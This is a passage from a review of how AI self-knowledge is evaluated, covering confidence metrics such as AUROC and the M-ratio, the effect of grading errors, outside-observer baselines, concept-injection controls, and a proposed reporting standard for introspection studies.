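| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 0.747 | 0.143 |

Mistral ranks first on both confidence measures but last or joint last on the M-ratio. Cacioli found that the models' order on the M-ratio depended almost entirely on how unequal the spread of confidence was between right and wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Mistral and the base version of Llama were at opposite extremes on that property.

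Normalising the information did not change the ranking. All four accuracies were close enough to 50% that H was nearly the same for every model, so the measure ranked them exactly as AUROC did. In general, dividing by H does not remove the effect of ability. In a two-option task, an ideal observer's confidence removes about 6% of the uncertainty when d′ is 1 and about 19% when d′ is 2. A score of 0.06 could therefore mean perfect monitoring on a hard task or poor monitoring on an easier one.

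In version 2, the models' ranking by information was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy on both sets of questions (a correlation of −1.00). Cacioli was cautious about this result because four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. There was also a simpler explanation, that an accurate model's remaining mistakes tend to be near misses that are hard for any confidence signal to detect.

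The grading errors described in the previous section offer another explanation. The program accepted an answer only if it was at least 85% similar to a reference answer, character by character. "The answer is Paris" is only 42% similar to "Paris", so the program could mark a right answer wrong because it was a full sentence.

Grading errors of this kind can produce such a pattern on their own. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. It writes half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers as full sentences, and it has low confidence in those and high confidence in its short answers. If the grading program marks half of the right full-sentence answers as wrong, it counts 45 answers as right, 30 of them with high confidence, and 55 as wrong, 20 of them with high confidence. Measured accuracy falls from 60% to 45% while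 AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.65, so the model looks less accurate but better at judging its own answers. If the model had higher confidence in its full-sentence answers instead, the same grading errors would push AUROC below 0.50.

Two findings were the same in versions 1 and 2. Confidence was more informative on some subjects than others, with arts and literature highest for every model in version 2. Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate but barely changed how informative their confidence was, except in the base version of Llama. Both findings compare a model with itself, so a program that grades one model's style more harshly than another's is less likely to distort them than to distort a ranking.

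### Can the ratio be used without two options?

Cacioli abandoned the ratio because open questions don't provide the first-order d′ it needs. In a two-option task, researchers calculate d′ from a table of answers against the truth, for example how often the model calls positive and negative sentences "positive". Meta-d′ comes from a second table, which shows how confident the model was when it was right or wrong. Open questions don't have two set answers, so researchers can't build the first table. Cacioli argues that if they use the confidence table for both numbers, the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model's metacognitive ability.

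Dai and Wang nevertheless use the ratio for four-option questions and maths problems, and their published definitions take both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence table. They define d′ as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold and F is the share of wrong answers above it. They define meta-d′ with the same formula and the same two shares. The two definitions can differ only in the threshold, which for d′ is supposed to be the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion". Dai and Wang don't explain what that criterion would be for a maths problem.

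Under the equal-variance model, z(H) − z(F) is the same at every threshold, so these definitions would give every model a ratio of 1. If confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones, the ratio depends on the thresholds chosen. For example, suppose confidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong answers, and a mean and standard deviation of 1.5 for right answers. A threshold of 0 gives a difference of 1.0, and a threshold of 1 gives 1.33. The ratio is 0.75 or 1.33, depending on which threshold the researcher uses for d′, even though the model and its ratings are the same.

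The published results don't fit these definitions well. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its ratio recovers the d′ that Dai and Wang must have used. On the 0–100 scale, this d′ is between about 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-5.2 was right 74% of the time and Qwen3-30B 58%, but both have an implied d′ of about 1.9. Moving to the 60–100 scale lowered GPT-5.2's meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.38, while its implied d′ stayed at 2.0. If d′ came from the confidence ratings, it would probably have changed too. Dividing by nearly the same number for every model does little to correct for differences in ability, so the ranking by efficiency is almost the same as the ranking by meta-d′ alone.

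Servajean and Servajean take a position between the two. They say that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open questions by relabelling the answers as correct or incorrect, but that this may break its assumptions. They prefer meta-d′ wherever it is applicable, and elsewhere advise caution when comparing conditions that differ in accuracy or bias. Rahnev's results support using the ratio in two-choice tasks, but they don't justify Dai and Wang's use of it, because Rahnev analysed only experiments with two options. Cacioli's objection is convincing for open questions. For questions with four options, a researcher could estimate d′ from accuracy, but would also need a model of how an ideal observer's confidence behaves in that case, which standard meta-d′ doesn't provide.

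### Matching the measure to the question

The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How well do the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC | Depends on how hard the model finds the task |
| How much of the evidence behind its answers does the model use in its ratings? | M-ratio | Needs two options and a d′ above about 1 |
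| How much uncertainty about correctness do the ratings remove? | Normalised information | Depends on ability and on the number of confidence levels |
| How accurate are the answers a user would accept? | Accuracy above a confidence cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

Normalised information works with any answer format, but it gives higher scores to models that use more confidence levels well. In Dayan's analysis of human ratings, the information increased up to about ten levels. Ratings from a model that mostly uses three values can't show distinctions that fine. The measure also doesn't depend on the direction of the ratings. A model that stated low confidence whenever it was right and high confidence whenever it was wrong would get a perfect score, although its AUROC would be zero. Dayan also describes a version that divides by the information in an ideal observer's confidence instead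 of by H. This version corrects for ability much as the M-ratio does, but it needs a first-order d′, so it has the same problem with open questions.

None of the first three measures shows which model would give a user the most right answers. A model with more informative confidence can still be the worse choice if it starts out much less accurate. In version 2 of Cacioli's paper, keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised Mistral's accuracy by 28 points, from 42.7% to 70.7%. Gemma gained only 17 points, but it started at 60.0% and reached 77.4%.

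## Could something without access to the model's internal states do as well?

Beating random guessing doesn't show that a model has privileged access to its internal states, because an outside observer with the same evidence might do just as well. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people did no better than such observers.

### What people know about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs, some chosen to influence a later task. For example, Nisbett and Wilson expected students who had memorised "ocean–moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known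 detergent or that their mothers used it.

The researchers then described the experiment to other people and asked how likely each pair was to affect the answers. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. They cite the psychologist Daryl Bem's argument that if two sets of reports don't differ, there is no need to assume that one comes from "a fount of privileged knowledge".

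Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can be right about themselves without privileged access. They predicted that people explaining their own behavior and outside observers would both be right only when the real cause was a plausible one. Even reliably correct self-reports are therefore weak evidence of introspection. The same applies to language models, which can learn about themselves from their training text.

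Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the human result has limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they asked for explanations seconds or minutes after the event. People might do better if interrupted mid-thought. In the word-pair experiment, neither group could tell which pairs had worked, so we can infer little from the tie about tasks on which people describe themselves accurately.

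### Choosing the observer

The comparison can be expressed as a margin:

margin = model's accuracy about itself − observer's accuracy about the model

If a model correctly predicts 70% of its own choices between two options and an observer also predicts 70% of them, both beat a coin toss, but the model has no advantage over the observer. With 200 questions, accuracies near 50% and independent errors, a difference of up to about ten points could easily be due to chance. A difference of zero is hard to interpret if both scores are at chance, because the task may have been too hard for anyone, or if both are near 100%, because neither could have done much better.

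Choosing the observer is the harder problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. In their view, this person is probably applying a general theory about parties, but can also check that none of their worst enemies came. An observer who doesn't know who came might do worse, but the person's advantage would come from having that information, not from any insight into what caused the enjoyment. For a language model, a fair observer's evidence would include the question, the conversation so far and examples of how the model usually behaves.

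An observer can also have too much evidence for a fair comparison. In the localisation experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the finished base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a linear probe. But the probe had access to the model's activations and was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model had none, so the probe's higher score is not evidence against privileged access.

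### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to find the right answer.

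The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, then trained a different model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage.

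These scores look low, but the questions often have many possible answers. A trivial strategy is to give the most common answer to each type of question, and GPT-4o scored slightly better than this before training, at 32.6%. After training, it scored about 17 points above that level, while Llama scored only about four points above it when predicting GPT-4o. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, still 13 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

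Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any further questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This experiment had no outside observer, and they treat it as indirect evidence.

The margin disappeared on the more practical question of whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5%. Both were far above the 50% baseline, so without GPT-4o's score for comparison, Llama's score would have looked like evidence of self-knowledge that only Llama could have. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about longer outputs, such as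 the sentiment of a film review they would write.

That failure fits self-simulation, the mechanism Binder and colleagues propose. When a model is asked for the second character of its reply to a prompt about mountains, it may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". It can't do this for a whole review in a single step. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but argue that it involves no monitoring, because the model only computes its usual answer and extracts a letter from it.

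Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another objection. A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two learned different associations from different training data. An observer trained on the same data would be a stricter test. But the size of the model's advantage depends partly on how different the observer is, since a more similar observer leaves less room for an advantage and an exact copy would always tie.

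Later studies have used both weaker and stronger comparisons. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), on tasks that included naming a particular word of a future reply. But the other models had no examples of the target model's behaviour, so they were weaker observers than those in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

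Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five product features, and the training data contained only the resulting choices. When they asked the trained models how much each feature mattered, the models' answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Models without this training scored close to zero, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result. But an observer who saw the choices could estimate the weights by regression, which is how the researchers measured them.

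### A stricter criterion

A model's temperature setting has become a test case for what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers its temperature from that sentence.

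Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less.

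Four GPT and Gemini models, run at temperatures from 0 to 2, were asked to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. Their accuracy was no better than chance for either, and they had no advantage on their own sentences.

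The first experiment shows clearly that the models were judging style. The second is less informative because both the models and the observers performed at chance. Temperature is also unusually hard to introspect on. The program that picks each word applies it after the network has finished its computation, so the network never receives the setting and can only infer it from how surprising the chosen words are. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about whether models can introspect on states that the network computes itself.

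It is also unclear whether the third party may run the model. Song and colleagues argue that inferring temperature from one's own text is not introspection, because a third party could prompt the model and make the same inference. By that reasoning, a third party could also run Llama on Binder and colleagues' prompts and read off the second character, using about the same compute and with perfect accuracy. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be simpler. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access. The result meets the criterion only if the third party may not run the model.

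### Testing self-knowledge through games

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by borrowing from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose track record it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should delegate them.

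A model could also delegate any question that looks hard, and the same problem affects the d′ scores from Park and colleagues' yes/no test. Ackerman controlled for this statistically, using each question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These variables stand in for what an outside observer could use to predict difficulty, so any pattern in the model's delegation that they don't explain might come from its knowledge of itself.

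Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between delegating and getting the question wrong never exceeded 0.3, or 9% of the remaining variation. It was above zero in many models, and newer models tended to do better. Delegation correlated more strongly with the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probability over the answer options, and this correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This suggests that some models use an internal signal of uncertainty, but that the signal poorly predicts whether they are right.

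The controls can account only for the cues that Ackerman measured. Another model's answer or delegation decision on the same question might reflect other signs of difficulty, such as a term that many models confuse with another. Adding that answer or decision to the controls would make the observer much stronger.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question it has already answered, but not the answer it gave. It is told that its answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it answered before. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers over that version, divided by the largest possible increase.

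Random guessing can do well on this score. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers to four-option questions after the neutral prompt. If it guesses at random after hearing that it was wrong, it will change 75% of them. That is an increase of 55 points out of a possible 80, or a score of 0.69, with no knowledge of the earlier answer. Ackerman found that some models seemed to use strategies that involve no introspection, but none of the alternatives tested could explain the modest success of the GPT models.

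### Labels made from a model's own activations

Other researchers have tried to test access to internal states directly, by turning a model's activations into labels and asking the model to predict them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They trained a probe to recognise unethical actions from the model's activations and used its output to sort the descriptions into two groups. The model then saw a series of descriptions with their group labels and had to label new ones. In another version, the labels came from principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most. Ji-An and colleagues took the models' success as evidence that they can monitor their own activations.

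Singh and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the labels from the sentences alone. A model given examples in which kind actions have one label and cruel actions the other can continue the pattern without monitoring its activations. To remove that pattern, they shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe, so that it still defined a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to whether an action was ethical. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

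For the principal components, the outside observer was a simple classifier trained on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the model processes them in context. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the models at predicting the labels. Although the labels came from the models' internal states, the words of the sentences were enough to predict them.

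Another possible explanation for the shuffled-label result is that an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from examples, even with access to the activations. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, and the model was given at most 499 examples. Accuracy was again low when Singh and colleagues gave more examples to a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, which makes this explanation less likely. They could test it directly by giving the same examples to a probe that reads the activations. If the probe also failed, the models' failure would be weak evidence that they lack access to their activations.

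Singh and colleagues applied the same method to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which examined conflicts between what a model has learned and claims in its prompt, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were present in the model's activations and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The model then had to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

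| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier: subject and prompt's answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier: learned answer and prompt's answer | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers did at least as well in every case, although they couldn't detect that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers relied on simple properties, such as how common a name is. But each classifier trained on 450 of the 900 cases, while the models saw only 30 examples. The comparison therefore shows that predicting the labels doesn't require privileged access, but not that an observer with 30 examples would have matched the models.

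Neither result proves that the models ignored their activations, and Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of these tests could require privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) designed such a version for a related ability, controlling activations. In Ji-An and colleagues' control task, a model could succeed by writing an obviously kind sentence. Aoki and colleagues instead made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and, after each turn, gave it a score from a probe on its activations. The model wasn't told what the probe measured, and the text contained no clue for an observer.

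With the sentiment sentences, the probe's output drifted upwards over the turns whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent. Ji-An and colleagues had reported control in some of the same Llama models, but the new task is much harder because the model has to infer an unknown target from a single number per turn. That difficulty may partly explain the weak results.

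### Adding a third possible cause

Concept injection avoids cues in the text because the prompt is identical with and without an injection. An observer who sees only the prompt can do no better than guess. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that the method satisfies the condition of privileged access. But they object that a model might detect only that something is unusual, not that its activations have changed.

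In an added condition, nothing is injected and the prompt itself pushes the model towards a concept. The prompt begins with 20 sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi", followed by the usual description of the experiment. If models detect injections specifically, they should not report one here.

When they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude, with few false alarms and a substantial detection rate. But both also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. The table below gives the appendix's figures for three other models.

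| Model | "Injection" when nothing happened | "Injection" after an injection | "Injection" after a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a manipulated prompt as after a real injection. Without the manipulated-prompt condition, its 10.9% hit rate and absence of false alarms would have looked like cautious but accurate detection.

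These mistakes are partly understandable. Telling a model that it can't stop thinking about sushi does, in a sense, put a thought into its mind, and neither answer describes this well. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with prompt manipulation as a third answer. Llama 3.1 70B still performed near chance and mostly answered "injection", while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both models had appeared to detect injections earlier, but neither could identify them reliably in this version.

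The result was less clear with a second wording of the three-option question. Llama 3.1 70B then answered as follows.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed injections to the two causes about equally often. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. When it reported any manipulation, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after injections and 38% after manipulated prompts, so its answers did separate the two causes, though weakly. Injections may have disturbed the model more, and it may have used "injection" for the stronger disturbances. The rates also varied widely between concepts.

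The bottom row is also strange because anyone who read the prompt could have identified the manipulation, yet Llama answered that nothing had happened in 55% of these trials. A reader with no access to activations could get all of these trials right and guess between the other two conditions, for an overall score of 67%, compared with Llama's 45%. Much of Llama's failure therefore came from a part of the test that required no introspection. It may not have understood that "prompt manipulation" in the question referred to the opening sentences.

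The choice of layer may also have made the causes harder to separate. In the main experiment, Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, and Qwen's best layers were also early. An injection this early is much like a change to the words in the prompt, as in the localisation experiments. A model that confuses an early injection with a strange prompt might still recognise a later one, and Claude did best in later layers.

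### Noticing a state without knowing its cause

A model that fails to name the source of a disturbance may still have noticed its own state. Someone can feel their heart racing without knowing whether the cause is fear or too much coffee. Singh and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, writing that a genuine monitor could represent its states while being "oblivious to their provenance". They also accept that a model could name the source correctly without monitoring anything, for example by detecting a telltale feature of injections.

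The paper argues only that success with two options is not enough to show that models track interventions on their activations, not that models can't introspect. The results from Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B support this narrower claim. A report of an injection is weak evidence of tampering if a strange prompt can trigger it just as easily.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent something about its own representations. A model uses its hidden states when it judges whether a sentence is positive, but nobody calls this introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and depend on internal states that no outsider can see, but the rule would not be monitoring those states as such. By this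 standard, even a perfect score on the three-option test would not settle whether a model introspects.

An internal feature that seems to represent an intervention may just be responding to large activations. Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing the feature with large activations that occur naturally and with interventions that leave activation size unchanged. They could also check whether the model uses the feature for anything else, such as hedging its answers when its processing has gone wrong.

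### What models learn when they learn to judge themselves

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what information trained confidence is based on. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic. Accuracy means the probability that the model gives to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training.

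The researchers then compared these predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, meaning how strongly its probability is concentrated on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log(m)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the m options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it isn't.

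On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, confidence followed accuracy closely. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it had not trained on, its confidence followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81), and it was highly confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on science or medical questions. A high correlation with accuracy can therefore hide errors made with full confidence, which matter most to users.

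Yax and colleagues describe a signal that follows the model's consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own internal state. They compare a signal that follows accuracy to third-person metacognition, because an outsider could also learn from examples which topics the model is good at. By this account, the more accurate signal needs no introspection. The first-person signal generalises better, but it can't show that an answer the model gives consistently is false.

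However, an outsider could also measure consistency, by asking the same question many times or reading the probabilities of the answer options. Consistency was also detectable from activations halfway through the network, so the trained probe wasn't relying only on the final output. To test whether this gives the model an advantage, researchers would have to compare its trained confidence with that of another model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues tried such a comparison on models from about 2022, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

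## What should a metacognition evaluation report?

Reporting a few more figures would have settled some of the disputes over models' self-knowledge. For example, Bai and colleagues' mean accuracy of 82.1% is compatible with models having either no ability or a modest ability to recognise their own writing. Counts of each model's "yes" and "no" answers would have shown which was the case. Published guidance already covers much of the general statistics, but tests of metacognition must also guard against response bias, weak baselines and rival explanations.

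### What others have already recommended

*How to measure metacognition* (2014), by the psychologists Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau, advises researchers to record performance and confidence on every trial. If people only rate their memory from one to ten, a wrong rating could reflect poor insight or reluctance to admit weakness. Trial-by-trial data let researchers separate bias, sensitivity and efficiency. Fleming and Lau urge researchers to measure sensitivity in ways that overall confidence doesn't distort.

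They also warn against second-order d′, which Park and colleagues used to score models' claims to know an answer. If the equal-variance assumption holds for the evidence behind the answers, it can't also hold for confidence. Second-order d′ may therefore change when a person or model merely becomes more confident overall. AUROC avoids this assumption but needs graded ratings.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that language model evaluations report the number of questions, the standard error and the number of clusters, or groups of related questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error. Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on it are too narrow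 for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which suit small samples of yes/no outcomes, or Bayesian intervals.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST introduced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A month later, its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, a claim about the nine concepts tested in a concept-injection study is different from a claim about concepts in general.

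In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that represent them on AI testing, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its joint advice is for evaluators to define what they are measuring, record every setting they try, check automated grading against human judgements and report uncertainty. The advice mainly concerns capability tests and doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

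In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues found that studies differ in task, model, temperature, sample size and method of measuring confidence, which makes their results hard to compare. They call for more systematic methods. Readers also need to know which version of a paper a finding comes from. For example, the survey repeats advice from the first version of Cacioli's paper to prefer models with a high M-ratio, but Cacioli has since stopped using that measure for open questions.

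For introspection, Singh and colleagues recommend stronger controls, along with evidence from inside the model that a separate process monitors its ordinary processing.

### A proposed standard

The following standard is a new proposal, and none of the organisations or researchers above has endorsed it, although several items adapt their advice. Any study can meet the minimum requirements. The additional requirements are for studies used to support claims of introspection. The last column gives an error or ambiguity that each item would have exposed.

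**Minimum for any study**

| Item | What to report | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and rivals | The ability tested, and other explanations that predict the same result | Godet treated locating an injection as introspection, but the model might just have found the odd sentence |
| Case counts | The number of positive and negative cases | In one test by Hahami and colleagues, every trial had an injection, so always claiming one would have scored 100% |
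| Response table | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each model | Bai and colleagues' mean accuracy and F1 scores allowed a mean balanced accuracy anywhere from 46% to 63% |
| Trivial strategies | The best score a fixed answer can get on each measure used | Chen and colleagues' method made the right decision 68.2% of the time, but always answering would have achieved 69% |
| Sensitivity and bias | d′ or AUROC, with the criterion or average confidence reported separately | Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written, but its ratings had an AUROC of up to 0.90 |
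| Prompts | Every wording tried, with its hit and false-alarm rates | Background text raised one Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% |
| Grading | Agreement with human labels, separately for each model | Cacioli's program missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's |
| Separate data | Which cases the researchers used to choose settings, and the results on new cases | Llama 3.1 8B scored 70% on injection strength at its best setting, but 18% across all settings |
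| Intervals | Uncertainty that allows for repeated concepts, questions and models | Ten models judged each of Bai and colleagues' texts, so treating all 10,000 judgements as independent would overstate the evidence |

**Additions for claims about introspection**

| Item | What to report | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Control questions | Answers to unrelated questions under the same manipulation | Injections moved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unrelated questions as far as its answers about detection |
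| Second format | Results from at least two answer formats, with the order of options rotated | Qwen 3.0 80B scored an estimated 78.4% on pairs of texts but 51.4% on single texts |
| Outside observer | The score of a person or program with the same evidence | Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own response to pressure with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5% |
| Rival cause | Answers when something other than the claimed cause produces a similar disturbance | Gemma 3 27B reported an injection after 10.9% of injections and 48.5% of manipulated prompts |

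Control questions should have the same form as the detection question and be about as likely to get a "yes" before the manipulation. Human labels should cover each model separately, because a grading program may penalise one model's style. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral fell from first to third of four models in how informative its confidence was.

Repeating each question makes the results more precise, up to a limit. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third and asking it four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding new questions can keep reducing the variance beyond that limit. An experimenter who can run 500 injections will therefore usually learn more about concepts in general by testing 500 concepts once each than by testing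 50 concepts ten times each.

### Choosing layers and settings

Concept-injection studies usually try many combinations of layer and strength and report the best. Suppose a model detects 10% of injections at every setting, and a researcher tries ten layers at four strengths, with 50 trials each. The best of the 40 settings will show a detection rate of about 20% on average, so reporting only that setting makes a real ability look twice as large as it is.

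Lindsey's 20% for Claude also came from the best setting, but luck probably explains little of it, since Claude Opus 4.1 still scored 18% with a reworded prompt.

Using one fixed layer would avoid the problem but could miss the ability. The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B used a single layer, far from the one where Lederman and Mahowald later got their best results. A search is therefore reasonable if the researcher then tests the chosen setting on new data.

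The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests using a few items for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 50 concepts, the final test would have 10 to 15. If the model detected 3 of 15, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 7% to 45%.

The network says these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. Concept vectors are easy to make, so the proportions can be reversed. If Lederman and Mahowald had tuned on 50 of their 821 concepts, the other 771 would have given an interval of about three percentage points either side of a 20% detection rate. The split has to be by concept. Otherwise, a concept such as "oceans" could be used both to choose the layer and to calculate the final result.

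Researchers should also publish the results for every setting, because a real effect will usually appear at neighbouring layers too, and a lucky result is less likely to.

### What no false alarms means

The usual error bar has zero width when a model raises no false alarms, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. This wrongly suggests that the false-alarm rate is known to be exactly zero.

Suppose the true false-alarm rate is F. The probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave reasonably plausible, called a one-sided 95% upper bound:

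upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, because the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.95%. With no false alarms in n trials, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first two rows match Lederman and Mahowald's tests of Qwen and Llama, and the third matches Lindsey's test of Claude. Summaries can easily omit the number of trials, which readers need to judge how strongly a result of 0% false positives supports a low false-positive rate. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes Lindsey's result as about 0% false positives. It also reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and 0% false positives.

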